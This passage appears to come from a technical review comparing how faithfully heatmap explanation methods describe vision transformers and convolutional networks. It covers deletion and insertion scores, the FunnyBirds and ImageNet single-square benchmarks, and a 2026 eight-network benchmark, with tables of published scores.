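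### Combining both removal orders

Blücher and colleagues suggest a measure called the symmetric relevance gain, which is the area between the curve for removing the least important regions first and the curve for removing the most important first. If the filler is the same, removing the least important regions first produces the same images as insertion, in reverse order. The measure then equals the insertion score minus the deletion score, and a random map scores zero on average.

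This cut the number of different rankings across the 40 versions of the test to seven. Those seven differed only in how they ordered neighbouring or low-ranked methods, so the measure is useful for choosing a heatmap method for one network.

It gives the perfect map a score of 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 for T and 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16 for C. Blücher and colleagues state that the best possible score is one regardless of the random-map baseline. Reaching that score would require confidence to stay high while nearly all of the unimportant patches are removed, which is impossible for an intolerant network. Two equally good maps can therefore still get very different scores.

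The real networks in their benchmark were less extreme. The variance of LRP's score across the 40 versions was 0.0110 for the gain with the most important regions first, 0.0128 for the gain with the least important first, and 0.0005 for the combination. Since half of the versions used the more tolerant ResNet-50, the combination seems to have removed much of the difference between the two networks. The benchmark had no transformer, so it is unclear whether this would also work between a ResNet-50 and a transformer.

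Even when the orders are combined, a method still benefits from using the same filler as the test. Shapley values scored 0.47 when the fillers matched and 0.40 with the worst mismatch, both above LRP's 0.35.

### Published scores for both kinds of network

*Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (2022) scored two heatmap methods across several convolutional networks and transformers. With iGOS++, which finds important regions by perturbing the image, insertion scores were between 0.90 and 0.97 on every network. With Score-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, they were mostly between 0.63 and 0.78. The scores depended more on the method than on the network. On LeViT-256, a transformer with some convolutional layers, the deletion score was 0.433 with Score-CAM but 0.117 with iGOS++. Someone using only Score-CAM might have concluded that LeViT-256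 was hard to explain.

A more recent and much larger test shows the same dependence on method. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, scored heatmaps for ViT-B/16, ViT-B/32 (which has larger patches) and ConvNeXt-S, a small ConvNeXt, on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They used three fillers, and the same filler for deletion as for insertion. Grad-CAM and their own method, AHA, ran on all three networks. AHA trains a separate network to draw heatmaps and rewards it for low deletion and high insertion scores on the classifier. These are the scores for the predicted class:

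| Method and filler | Deletion, ViT-B/16 | Deletion, ConvNeXt-S | Insertion, ViT-B/16 | Insertion, ConvNeXt-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, black | 0.254 | 0.237 | 0.456 | 0.595 |
| Grad-CAM, average colour | 0.280 | 0.308 | 0.488 | 0.661 |
| Grad-CAM, blur | 0.323 | 0.279 | 0.550 | 0.624 |
| AHA, black | 0.120 | 0.132 | 0.569 | 0.557 |
| AHA, average colour | 0.133 | 0.194 | 0.599 | 0.606 |
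| AHA, blur | 0.162 | 0.196 | 0.666 | 0.611 |

With Grad-CAM, ConvNeXt-S beats ViT-B/16 on insertion whether the filler is black, blur or the average colour. On deletion, it wins with black and blur but loses with the average colour. Insertion minus deletion, averaged over the fillers, is 0.352 for ConvNeXt-S and 0.212 for ViT-B/16. But Grad-CAM had the worst deletion and insertion scores of the eight existing methods that Schinagl and colleagues tried on ViT-B/16, while no existing method beat it on ConvNeXt-S. The comparison therefore probably shows mainly that Grad-CAM suits convolutional networks better.

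With AHA, ViT-B/16 beats ConvNeXt-S on deletion with every filler, and its combined score is 0.473, compared with 0.417 for ConvNeXt-S. AHA learns to score well on these same tests, so its scores roughly indicate what a good map can achieve on each network. The transformer's small lead could mean that its predictions are easier to explain, or only that it tolerates missing pixels better. Random-map baselines would help distinguish these explanations, but Schinagl and colleagues report none.

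Calibration may also have affected the results. Schinagl and colleagues repeated the deletion test using accuracy instead of probability. Averaged over the fillers, Grad-CAM's deletion score based on probability was slightly better on ConvNeXt-S (0.275) than on ViT-B/16 (0.286), but its score based on accuracy was clearly better on ViT-B/16 (0.335) than on ConvNeXt-S (0.391). This reversal would occur if ConvNeXt-S gave fairly low probabilities to labels that it still ranked first.

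The two transformers also differ considerably from each other. Grad-CAM's combined score on ViT-B/32 was 0.296, which is closer to its score on ConvNeXt-S than to its score on ViT-B/16. If a study included only one transformer, readers could easily mistake an effect of patch size for an effect of attention.

*Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (2025) compares heatmap methods on several networks and treats insertion as the main score, on the grounds that deletion produces unfamiliar images and can mislead. This may be sensible for ranking methods on one network, but it is risky for comparing networks, because insertion can be far more sensitive than deletion to how well a network tolerates missing patches. Between T and C, the perfect map's deletion score differs by 0.01 and its insertion score by 0.65.

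Combining scores from separate papers is riskier still. When Schinagl and colleagues switched to another group's protocol, which uses 5,000 high-confidence images and adapts the insertion blur to each image, Grad-CAM's insertion score on ViT-B/16 rose from 0.498 to 0.737. That increase is nearly twice the gap between ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-S under the original protocol.

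## Two benchmarks designed to compare different networks

Two benchmarks from the Technical University of Darmstadt avoid most of the problems that tolerance and calibration cause. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) tested heatmaps on computer-generated birds in *FunnyBirds*, and a year later Hesse and colleagues built a similar test for ImageNet photographs. In both, they first trained the networks on images with missing regions so that the removal would be in-domain. They then removed one region at a time, recorded how far the class score fell, and checked whether the heatmap ranked the regions in the same order as the drops in score.

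Ranking the patches solves the problem illustrated by the invented networks T and C. Removing an important patch lowers T's confidence from 1 to 0.5 and C's from 1 to 0.4. Removing an unimportant patch leaves T's confidence at 1 and lowers C's to 0.8. C's confidence falls further in both cases, but the order of the patches is the same, so any given heatmap gets the same score on both networks. On any network, a random heatmap has an average correlation of 0 and a perfect ranking has a correlation of 1.

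### Birds with removable parts

FunnyBirds contains 50,500 pictures of 50 invented bird species, 50,000 for training and 500 for testing. Every bird has the same body and five added parts, chosen from 4 beaks, 3 kinds of eyes, 4 kinds of feet, 9 tails and 6 kinds of wings. The designers picked the 50 species at random from the 2,592 possible combinations. Viewpoint, lighting and background objects vary from picture to picture. A human expert named the right species in 97.4% of the test pictures.

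A program removes a part by rendering the scene again without it, so a bird can lose its beak, for example, without any filler or sharp-edged hole in the picture. A network trained only on complete birds might still produce odd outputs for such pictures, so Hesse and colleagues removed between zero and five random parts from each picture in half of the training set. A bird without a tail may fit several species, so the training counted every species that has all the remaining parts as a correct answer.

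The main comparison is between VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. All three started from ImageNet weights and reached nearly the same accuracy on the birds, between 98% and 100%.

To test a heatmap, the researchers add up its values inside the outline of each of the five parts. Correctness, the score closest to faithfulness, equals ½ + ρ/2, where ρ is the rank correlation between the five sums and the five drops in the class score, averaged over the test pictures. A correctness of 0.5 means no correlation, and 0.75 means a correlation of 0.5.

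Completeness measures whether a map marks enough parts without marking too many. A part counts as marked if its share of the heatmap's total exceeds a threshold. The researchers average three checks:

1. The marked parts should cover a set of parts that is sufficient to identify the species.
2. The prediction should stay the same when only the marked parts remain.
3. The prediction should change when the marked parts are gone.

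A map that marks everything would do well on all three measures. The researchers therefore average the result with a fourth measure, the share of unimportant parts and background objects that the map leaves unmarked. An item is unimportant if removing it lowers the class score by less than 5%.

Contrastivity measures whether the map changes properly with the class. If a bird has the beak and feet of species A and the wings and tail of species B, the map for A should give more weight to the beak and feet, and the map for B to the wings and tail. Guessing would score 0.5.

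### Results on the birds

These are the correctness scores, where higher is better. "Input × gradient" multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value.

| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Integrated Gradients, absolute values | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Input × gradient | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
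| Rollout | – | – | 0.76 |
| Method of Chefer and colleagues | – | – | 0.74 |

ViT-B/16 scores higher than ResNet-50 with four of the five shared methods but lower than VGG-16 with four of the five. The averages over these methods are 0.68 for VGG-16, 0.66 for ViT-B/16 and 0.55 for ResNet-50, so VGG-16 is much closer to the transformer than to the other convolutional network.

The transformer scores highest with RISE, at a correlation of 0.58, compared with 0.12 for ResNet-50. ResNet-50's coarse grid of 49 cells may explain some of its low Grad-CAM score, since eyes and beaks are small, but it can't explain the gap between the two networks under RISE, which doesn't use the grid. Rollout on the transformer has a higher correctness than any method on ResNet-50, though a lower one than RISE on the transformer.

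The other two scores give a slightly different picture:

| Method | Completeness, VGG-16 | Completeness, ResNet-50 | Completeness, ViT-B/16 | Contrastivity, VGG-16 | Contrastivity, ResNet-50 | Contrastivity, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Integrated Gradients, absolute values | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
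| RISE | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| Input × gradient | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.90 | – | – | – |
| Rollout | – | – | 0.81 | – | – | – |
| Method of Chefer and colleagues | – | – | 0.90 | – | – | 0.95 |

ViT-B/16 again ranks between the two convolutional networks on average completeness, but it ranks last on contrastivity, mainly because Grad-CAM's maps for different species were no better than chance on the transformer. The method of Chefer and colleagues does not have this problem.

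Hesse and colleagues also average the three scores into one. The best method on VGG-16, Grad-CAM, and the best on ViT-B/16, Chefer and colleagues' method, both average 0.86, while the best on ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients, averages 0.81. BagNet, a convolutional network designed to be easy to explain, scores higher than all three, at 0.90. Neither kind of network leads, whether one compares the same method across networks or the best method for each.

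Some of the gaps between networks are too small to interpret. Training each network a second time changed the correctness of Integrated Gradients by 0.015 on VGG-16, 0.022 on ResNet-50 and 0.031 on ViT-B/16. The difference of 0.02 between VGG-16 and ViT-B/16 with this method could therefore easily be due to chance, but the transformer's lead of 0.23 over ResNet-50 with RISE is far larger than any of these changes. Retraining the transformer also changed the results of two of the completeness checks by more than 0.1.

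### Reruns with other methods and other removals

In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) ran six gradient-based methods on the same three designs. On correctness, ViT-B/16 beat ResNet-50 with all six methods and VGG-16 with four. Its average correctness was 0.70, compared with 0.66 for VGG-16 and 0.54 for ResNet-50. ViT-B/16 again had the lowest average contrastivity. Its lead over ResNet-50 on correctness therefore looks reliable, but whether it beats VGG-16 depends on the choice of methods.

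In *DECAF*, Lei You (2026) repeated the RISE test on the three published networks and came within 0.005 of the original correctness on each. The paper also tests the networks with two ways of removing bird parts that were not used in their training, by inpainting the parts from their surroundings or by replacing them with background texture. The size of a part's effect under clean removal had a rank correlation of only 0.39 with its effect under these other removals on ResNet-50, 0.31 on VGG-16 and 0.28 on ViT-B/16. A heatmap that correctly predicts the effect of a part's absence may therefore be a poor guide to the effect of covering it.

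The order of the networks also changed with the unfamiliar removals, and VGG-16 came last instead of first or second. DECAF, Lei You's own heatmap method, reveals an image in stages and counts only responses that agree with the final effect. Its maps had a correlation of 0.475 on ViT-B/16, 0.451 on ResNet-50 and 0.293 on VGG-16. Some of this change may be missingness bias, because these removals are not in-domain.

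None of these follow-ups adds a second transformer. Myana and colleagues used eleven networks in their other experiments but only the original three designs on the birds, and *OMENN* (2024) reuses the existing ViT-B/16 and VGG-16. The bird images are also much simpler than photographs, because five parts determine the species and the background contains no useful clues. Hesse and colleagues tried more realistic backgrounds and textures, but the networks learned to ignore them and the results hardly changed.

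### From bird parts to squares in photographs

Nobody can re-render an ImageNet photograph without the dog's ears. For their 2024 benchmark, Hesse and colleagues therefore went back to blank patches and made them familiar to the network. They call the result the in-domain single-deletion score:

1. Divide the image into 16 squares, four across and four down. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each square is 56 pixels wide.
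2. Take a network already trained on ImageNet and train it for another 30 passes through the collection. In half of the images, blank out one random square.
3. Run the network on an intact test image and record its score for the correct class before the softmax, known as the logit.
4. Blank out each of the 16 squares in turn and record how far the logit falls.
5. Add up the heatmap's values in each square.
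6. Calculate the rank correlation between the 16 sums and the 16 falls, and average it over the test images.

In symbols, with N images xₙ, class logit f, heatmap sums Aₙₘ for square m, and rank correlation r taken over the 16 squares, the score is

(1/N) Σₙ r(Aₙₘ, f(xₙ) − f(xₙ without square m))

The second step uses a proportion of one half so that the training images match the proportions in the test. The test compares the intact image with a damaged version 16 times, so intact and damaged images carry equal weight, and each square is missing equally often.

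Unlike ROAR, the test needs only one retrained network for all heatmap methods. The missing square is chosen at random, so its position gives no information about the class.

Suppose, for example, that blanking each of four squares in turn lowers the logit by 4.0, 1.5, 0.5 and −0.2 (the logit rises for the last one), and that the heatmap sums for those squares are 0.50, 0.10, 0.25 and 0.05. The heatmap ranks the first and last squares correctly but swaps the middle two. With n squares and rank differences d, the rank correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), which here is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

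Halving all the logits, as in the earlier calibration example, would turn the falls into 2.0, 0.75, 0.25 and −0.1. Their order wouldn't change, so the score would still be 0.8. Any rescaling that keeps larger logits larger also keeps the falls in order, because all 16 start from the same intact logit. Halving the logits would also halve the values in a gradient-based heatmap, but its squares would keep their order. A change of calibration alone therefore can't raise the score.

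### What the extra training does

Hesse and colleagues checked the extra training by blanking out, for every image, the one square whose loss did the most damage. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Network | Intact, before | Intact, after | Worst square missing, before | Worst square missing, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 71.6 | 72.1 | 36.4 | 46.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 76.9 | 41.9 | 54.0 |
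| ViT-B/16 | 81.4 | 82.7 | 57.9 | 64.6 |
| BagNet-33 | 64.2 | 68.4 | 47.4 | 55.2 |

Every network became better at handling images with a missing square, and none lost accuracy on intact images. ViT-B/16 improved less than ResNet-50 on images with a missing square, presumably because it was already better at handling missing regions.

Fine-tuning changes the network, so the heatmaps explain a slightly different network from the original. The probability for the correct class differed on average by 0.049 between the original and fine-tuned ResNet-50, and by 0.028 between the two versions of VGG-16, compared with 0.133 between the original ResNet-50 and the original VGG-16. This suggests that the fine-tuned networks still work much like the originals, though the researchers checked only the two convolutional networks.

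The score is also fairly insensitive to its settings. On ResNet-50, the ranking of heatmap methods correlated at 0.99 with the ranking under random-noise filler and at 0.96 with the one under blur. Using 4 or 64 squares instead of 16 gave correlations of 0.93 and 0.90. But with 64 squares, most methods scored between 0 and 0.06, too low to tell them apart.

### Low scores on ResNet-50

Hesse and colleagues compared their score with two older tests on ResNet-50. One is step-by-step deletion, which they set up so that higher is better. The other removes single squares but skips the extra training. "Uniform noise" and "black" refer here to the image from which Integrated Gradients starts its path:

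| Method | Step-by-step deletion | Single squares, original network | Single squares, fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, uniform noise | 0.198 | 0.261 | 0.255 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.537 | 0.342 | 0.236 |
| Integrated Gradients, black | 0.162 | 0.208 | 0.196 |
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.192 | 0.131 |
| Input × gradient | 0.124 | 0.056 | 0.070 |

Grad-CAM ranks first on both older tests but falls below Integrated Gradients when the network is trained on images with blank squares. Switching from single squares to step-by-step deletion has an even larger effect than this training, especially for RISE.

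On ResNet-50, the best general method reaches a correlation of only 0.255, so all of these maps are rather poor at ranking 16 squares. Networks designed for explanation do better. B-cos, a ResNet-50 whose layers learn weights that line up with their inputs, scored 0.314 with its own maps, and BagNet-33 scored 0.797.

BagNet-33 is a convolutional network that scores patches 33 pixels wide separately and then combines the scores. Its heatmap shows the contributions it adds up, so removing one square changes little beyond the contributions shown there. This design also reduces accuracy, and after the extra training BagNet-33 is 8.5 points behind ResNet-50. It is still a strong counterexample to the idea that a network needs attention to have faithful heatmaps.

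### The transformer comes last

Hesse and colleagues ran the test on three standard networks. Heatmap methods scored highest on VGG-16, lower on ResNet-50 and lowest on ViT-B/16. The methods ranked similarly on all three. On ViT-B/16, the best were the relevance propagation of Chefer and colleagues, which was made for transformers, and Integrated Gradients with uniform noise, a general method that matched it. Rollout, which uses only attention weights, finished in the middle.

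The 2024 paper presents this comparison as a plot, but Lei You later repeated part of it on the full validation set and published the numbers. The scores for Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50 were within 0.003 of the originals.

| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, uniform noise | 0.494 | 0.252 | 0.137 |
| Integrated Gradients, black | 0.400 | 0.194 | 0.125 |
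| DECAF, five stages | 0.640 | 0.361 | 0.089 |

With uniform noise, Integrated Gradients scores less than a third as high on ViT-B/16 as on VGG-16, and DECAF's score drops even more steeply. DECAF has an advantage in this test because it blanks out the same squares that the test does, but it has that advantage on every network.

This is the most direct evidence against the claim that transformers have more faithful heatmaps. The test uses real photographs, all the networks were trained on images with parts removed, and calibration doesn't affect the score. However, the test includes only one transformer, and Lei You's rerun uses the same three network designs.

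### Depth, width and accuracy

Architecture is only one of the differences that affect the score. Hesse and colleagues also varied the design of ResNet:

- Scores fell steadily as they went from 18 layers to 50, 101 and 152. VGG networks showed the same trend.
- A wider ResNet-50, with more filters per layer, scored lower with most methods.
- Removing batch normalisation, a step that rescales the values inside the network, raised the score for every method tested.
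- Removing the bias terms as well, which are constants that layers add to their outputs, raised it further for nearly all methods.

Most of the changes that lowered the heatmap score also raised accuracy. Accuracy on intact images rose from 70.6% for the 18-layer ResNet to 78.8% for the 152-layer one, while removing batch normalisation and bias terms from ResNet-50 lowered it from 76.9% to 73.3%. Across all the networks, those with higher accuracy tended to have lower best scores.

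ViT-B/16 fits this trend. At 82.7%, it is the most accurate network in the study by almost four points, so the study has no convolutional network of similar accuracy to compare it with. Its low score could be due to its accuracy or size rather than attention. A modern convolutional network such as ConvNeXt would be a better match than VGG-16, which dates from 2014 and has no batch normalisation in its standard version.

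Accuracy cannot distort the comparison on FunnyBirds in the same way, since all three networks classify nearly every bird correctly. There, ViT-B/16 beat ResNet-50.

### Squares that do not fit the tokens

A 56-pixel square is three and a half ViT-B/16 tokens wide, so blanking it out covers nine tokens completely, half of each of six others and a quarter of one more. The network therefore receives seven tokens that mix filler with real content. Methods that give one value per token, such as rollout, also have to spread some of these values over two or four squares.

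This might lower the transformer's score, though that is an inference and the effect is probably small. The extra training used the same squares, so ViT-B/16 had already been trained on these half-blank tokens. ResNet-50 has a similar problem, because each of its final cells corresponds to a width of 32 pixels, which makes a square 1.75 cells wide. Integrated Gradients still scores much lower on ViT-B/16, even though it gives a value to every pixel.

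### When single squares hardly matter

A more serious possibility is that the transformer's 16 falls are harder to rank. Rank correlation gives the order of unimportant squares as much weight as the order of important ones. Suppose only two squares matter and the effects of the other 14 are tiny fluctuations. A heatmap that ranks those two correctly and orders the rest at random scores 0.33 on average. If four squares matter, a heatmap that ranks those four correctly and orders the rest at random averages 0.58, even though both heatmaps identify every square that matters.

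A network that tolerates missing squares may have few squares with clear effects. *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* finds that transformers and ConvNeXt tend to base a decision jointly on many patches, so losing some only lowers confidence. This difference from other networks may depend on how networks normalise their values. The accuracies after the extra training also fit this explanation. Removing the most damaging square lowers accuracy by 25.8 points for VGG-16, 23.0 for ResNet-50 and 18.2 for ViT-B/16, and the heatmap scores rank these networks in the same order. However, BagNet-33 loses only 13.2 points and has the highest heatmap score, so small losses alone do not make a network hard to explain. The contributions in BagNet-33 simply add up, which may keep even small drops predictable.

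Lei You's rerun also ranks the squares by the size of their actual effect, ignoring whether the logit fell or rose, and scores this ranking like a heatmap. The correlation would be 1 if blanking out a square always lowered the logit, and close to zero if rises and falls were equally common and similar in size. It was 0.673 on VGG-16, 0.378 on ResNet-50 and 0.062 on ViT-B/16.

Blanking out a square seems to raise the transformer's class score almost as often as it lowers it. Some rises may be genuine, for example when the square contained a second object that supported another class. Others may be small fluctuations that no heatmap could be expected to predict. Either way, a map without negative values, such as one from rollout or Grad-CAM, cannot show that removing a square raises the class score. Signs also matter on ResNet-50, where taking absolute values cut the benchmark score of Integrated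 Gradients with uniform noise from 0.255 to 0.125.

The same measurement on FunnyBirds gave 1.000 for VGG-16, 0.983 for ViT-B/16 and 0.757 for ResNet-50. Removing a part almost always lowered the transformer's score for the right species but had mixed effects on ResNet-50's. On both benchmarks, heatmap methods did worst on the network where removals had the most mixed effects. This could explain why they did better on ViT-B/16 than on ResNet-50 with the birds but worse with photographs, although with only three networks the pattern could be a coincidence.

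## The August 2026 benchmark of thirteen methods on eight networks

The Darmstadt benchmarks tested only one standard transformer, so their results may depend on quirks of ViT-B/16 rather than on attention. In August 2026, Nishankar and colleagues released the benchmark *Does Explainability Transfer?*. It covers seven transformers, some of which also contain convolutional layers, but only one convolutional network, ResNet-50.

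The images are 1,000 photographs from ImageNet-S, which adds exact object outlines to ImageNet pictures. Each heatmap explains the class that the network predicted. The networks are publicly available trained versions with roughly 9 to 88 million parameters:

| Network | How information moves between positions |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolution |
| ViT-B/16 | Attention between all tokens |
| Swin-B | Attention inside small windows |
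| PVT-v2-B2 | Attention to a reduced set of keys and values |
| MaxViT-S | Attention inside blocks and across a sparse grid that spans the image |
| MobileViT-v2 | Convolution mixed with attention |
| EfficientViT-B1 and B2 | Linear attention |

Apart from a normalising factor, linear attention replaces softmax(QKᵀ)V with φ(Q)(φ(K)ᵀV), where φ is a simple function applied to each entry. The network multiplies the keys by the values first, so it never computes a weight for each pair of tokens. This reduces computation on large images but leaves no attention table to display.

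Eleven of the thirteen methods run on all eight networks. Six of them use gradients at the input: plain gradients, input × gradient, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, VarGrad (which takes the variance over noisy copies instead of the average) and GradientSHAP (which averages over several baseline images). The other five are Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, RISE, LIME and Occlusion, which slides a blank square across the image and records how far the class probability falls. Rollout and AttnLRP run only on ViT-B/16.

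### What the scores measure

The benchmark uses two localisation scores. For the box score, Nishankar and colleagues draw the smallest box that contains the object's outline and check whether the heatmap's highest pixel falls inside it. The boxes cover 59% of the image on average, and a random point scored 0.61. The outline score is the share of the heatmap's total value that lies inside the outline. Outlines cover 18% of the image, so a uniform map would score 0.18. A map that always peaks on the object but puts half of its total value on the background would get a box score of 1.00 and an outline score of 0.50.

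The stability score, Max-Sensitivity, is the largest change in the heatmap across three slightly altered copies of the image. Zero means no change, and there is no upper limit.

The first faithfulness score, Faithfulness Correlation, works as follows:

1. Pick 224 random pixels, which is less than half a percent of the image, and replace them with a filler.
2. Record how far the class score falls, and add up the heatmap's values at those pixels.
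3. Repeat this 20 times with different pixels.
4. Calculate the correlation between the 20 falls and the 20 sums.

The second, Faithfulness Estimate, goes through the pixels in order of importance instead of at random. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019) describes the basic version, which replaces the most important feature, records the probability, restores the feature and moves on to the next. The score is the correlation between the features' importance and the resulting probabilities, with the sign set so that higher is better. Nishankar and colleagues take 448 pixels at a time, or 112 groups per image.

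### Boxes and outlines

Grad-CAM had a perfect box score of 1.00 on Swin-B, MaxViT-S and MobileViT-v2, but its outline scores on the same networks were 0.51, 0.60 and 0.55. Nishankar and colleagues conclude that the box test is too easy, and they are right, since a random point passes it 61% of the time. But part of the drop comes from scoring the whole map instead of only its highest pixel, so the lower outline scores do not mean that the peaks missed the object.

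They calculated outline scores for six methods. These are the results on five of the networks, where higher is better:

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | MaxViT-S | MobileViT-v2 | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Input × gradient | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| VarGrad | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
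| Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.30 |

ResNet-50 beats ViT-B/16 with all six methods, and on the box score it does so with all eleven shared methods. The lead varies widely by method, from almost nothing with Grad-CAM (0.02) to 0.18 with VarGrad.

ResNet-50 and MobileViT-v2 both average 0.50 over the six methods, and the other six networks average between 0.39 and 0.42. ResNet-50 is purely convolutional and MobileViT-v2 mixes convolution with attention, so convolutional layers may help heatmaps land on the object. This is a guess based on only two networks, and it concerns localisation rather than faithfulness.

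On ViT-B/16, both attention-based methods scored below Grad-CAM's 0.93 on the box test. AttnLRP scored 0.83, and rollout scored 0.64, barely more than a random point would.

### How well method rankings transfer

Nishankar and colleagues mainly asked whether a method that does well on one network also does well on others. They ranked the methods by box score on each network and correlated the rankings for every pair of networks. The average correlation was 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.48). Identical rankings would give 1, and shuffled rankings gave 0.00 on average. The correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 was only 0.17.

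The published box scores for ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 have a correlation of about 0.48. Much of the disagreement comes from Grad-CAM++, whose score falls from 0.97 on ResNet-50 to 0.49 on ViT-B/16. The correlation for the other ten methods is about 0.73. Most of the methods therefore rank in roughly the same order on both networks, even though they all score lower on the transformer.

That helps reconcile the result with *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, which found that rankings usually generalise well across two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and EfficientNet, and the transformer DeiT. It lists two exceptions, LRP and the family of methods that includes Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++. It also used 20 scores, so one saturated test had less influence.

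Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, ranked SmoothGrad first of eleven methods on ResNet-50 but last on a vision transformer, across ordinary photographs and medical images. Their ranking combines faithfulness, localisation and stability, so a low score on any of the three can lower a method's rank.

### Grad-CAM on linear attention

Grad-CAM localises well on most of the transformers but badly on the two EfficientViTs, where its box scores are 0.70 and 0.55 and its outline scores are 0.39 and 0.27. VarGrad's outline scores on the same two networks are 0.54 and 0.57, so the networks don't fully explain Grad-CAM's poor results.

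Nishankar and colleagues checked that EfficientViT ends in a 7 by 7 grid like Swin's, so Grad-CAM has a proper grid to use. They suggest that linear attention spreads information over the whole grid, so cells that cover the object differ less from cells that do not. In 20 images, they measured the cell-to-cell variation in the strength of the final features, which relative to the average was 0.29 for EfficientViT and 0.56 for Swin. This fits their explanation, but the comparison is small and the networks also differ in other ways.

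The benchmark's faithfulness scores don't show the collapse of Grad-CAM that the paper describes. On Faithfulness Estimate, Grad-CAM scores 0.149 and 0.114 on the two EfficientViTs, its second- and third-best results across the eight networks. Its worst result, −0.093, is on MaxViT-S, where it has its best outline score. Faithfulness Estimate isn't very reliable, so this doesn't prove that the off-object maps are right, but EfficientViT might really use the background in some pictures.

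### Why Grad-CAM++ becomes unstable

On the stability score, where lower is better, Grad-CAM++ averages 0.19 on ResNet-50 and 17.2 on ViT-B/16. The likely cause is a division in its formula. Plain Grad-CAM weights each feature map by an average of first derivatives. Grad-CAM++ also gives each cell of a feature map its own weight:

α = Y″ / (2Y″ + S·Y‴)

Here Y″ and Y‴ are the second and third derivatives of the class score with respect to that cell, and S is the sum of the feature map over all cells. If Y″ is 1 and S·Y‴ is −1.9, the weight is 1/0.1 = 10. If a tiny change to the image moves S·Y‴ to −2.1, the weight becomes −10.

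The formula's derivation assumes that the class score is a weighted sum of the feature maps. That holds for ResNet-50 but not for ViT-B/16, because attention contains a softmax. Nishankar and colleagues argue that attention between all tokens makes a near-zero denominator more likely, because the third-order part then adds up many terms of different signs, while windowed attention leaves only a few. The claim about windowed attention does not fit the formula, in which S covers the whole feature map on every network. It is still plausible that division by nearly zero causes the instability.

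They also reran both methods on 100 images with their own code. Besides the averages, they counted the images for which Grad-CAM++ gave a constant, meaningless map:

| Network | Grad-CAM, median | Grad-CAM++, median | Grad-CAM++, mean | Constant maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.24 | 2.03 | 18.1 | 12 |
| Swin-B | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.25 | 0.77 | 1.53 | 78 |
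| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 276 | 16 |

Outliers inflate the means. On ViT-B/16, the worst image scored 523, and on EfficientViT-B1 a single image scored about 23,000. Grad-CAM++ is roughly ninety times less stable on ViT-B/16 than on ResNet-50 by the original averages, but about eleven times less stable by the median. This is still a large difference, and the constant maps are a separate, serious failure. Swin-B does not have these problems, so a study that tested Grad-CAM++ on only one transformer could have reached opposite conclusions depending on which one it chose.

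VarGrad has a similar outlier on Swin-B, where it averages 73.5, compared with 0.61 on ResNet-50. A few images dominate the Swin-B average. Nishankar and colleagues suspect that the noise VarGrad adds causes sudden jumps at the edges of Swin's attention windows, but they did not test this.

ResNet-50 has a better stability score than ViT-B/16 with ten of the eleven shared methods. The exception is RISE, which scores 0.327 on ResNet-50 and 0.186 on ViT-B/16. The most stable result in the benchmark is rollout's 0.090 on ViT-B/16, but rollout's maps are nearly flat, so there is little in them to change.

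### Two attempts to measure faithfulness

Faithfulness Correlation was close to useless here, with all averages between −0.072 and 0.085. Nishankar and colleagues applied a Friedman test, which ranks the methods on each network and checks whether some rank consistently higher than others. They found no evidence that any method was better than another (p = 0.57).

Scores for individual images had a standard deviation of about 0.23. Chance alone would produce the same spread, because correlations between 20 pairs of unrelated numbers have a standard deviation of 1/√19, or 0.23. The random sets of pixels are probably too small and too alike. Removing 224 scattered pixels out of 50,176 barely changes a prediction, and on a smooth heatmap any 224 random pixels have almost the same sum. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) uses the same toolkit, Quantus, but removes patches instead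 of random pixels. Nishankar and colleagues limit their conclusion to the settings they tried.

Faithfulness Estimate shows larger differences. The averages in this table are recalculated from the published scores for the eleven shared methods:

| Network | Average | Best method |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.117 | RISE, 0.243 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.104 | Grad-CAM, 0.229 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.076 | Plain gradients, 0.156 |
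| MobileViT-v2 | 0.024 | RISE, 0.134 |
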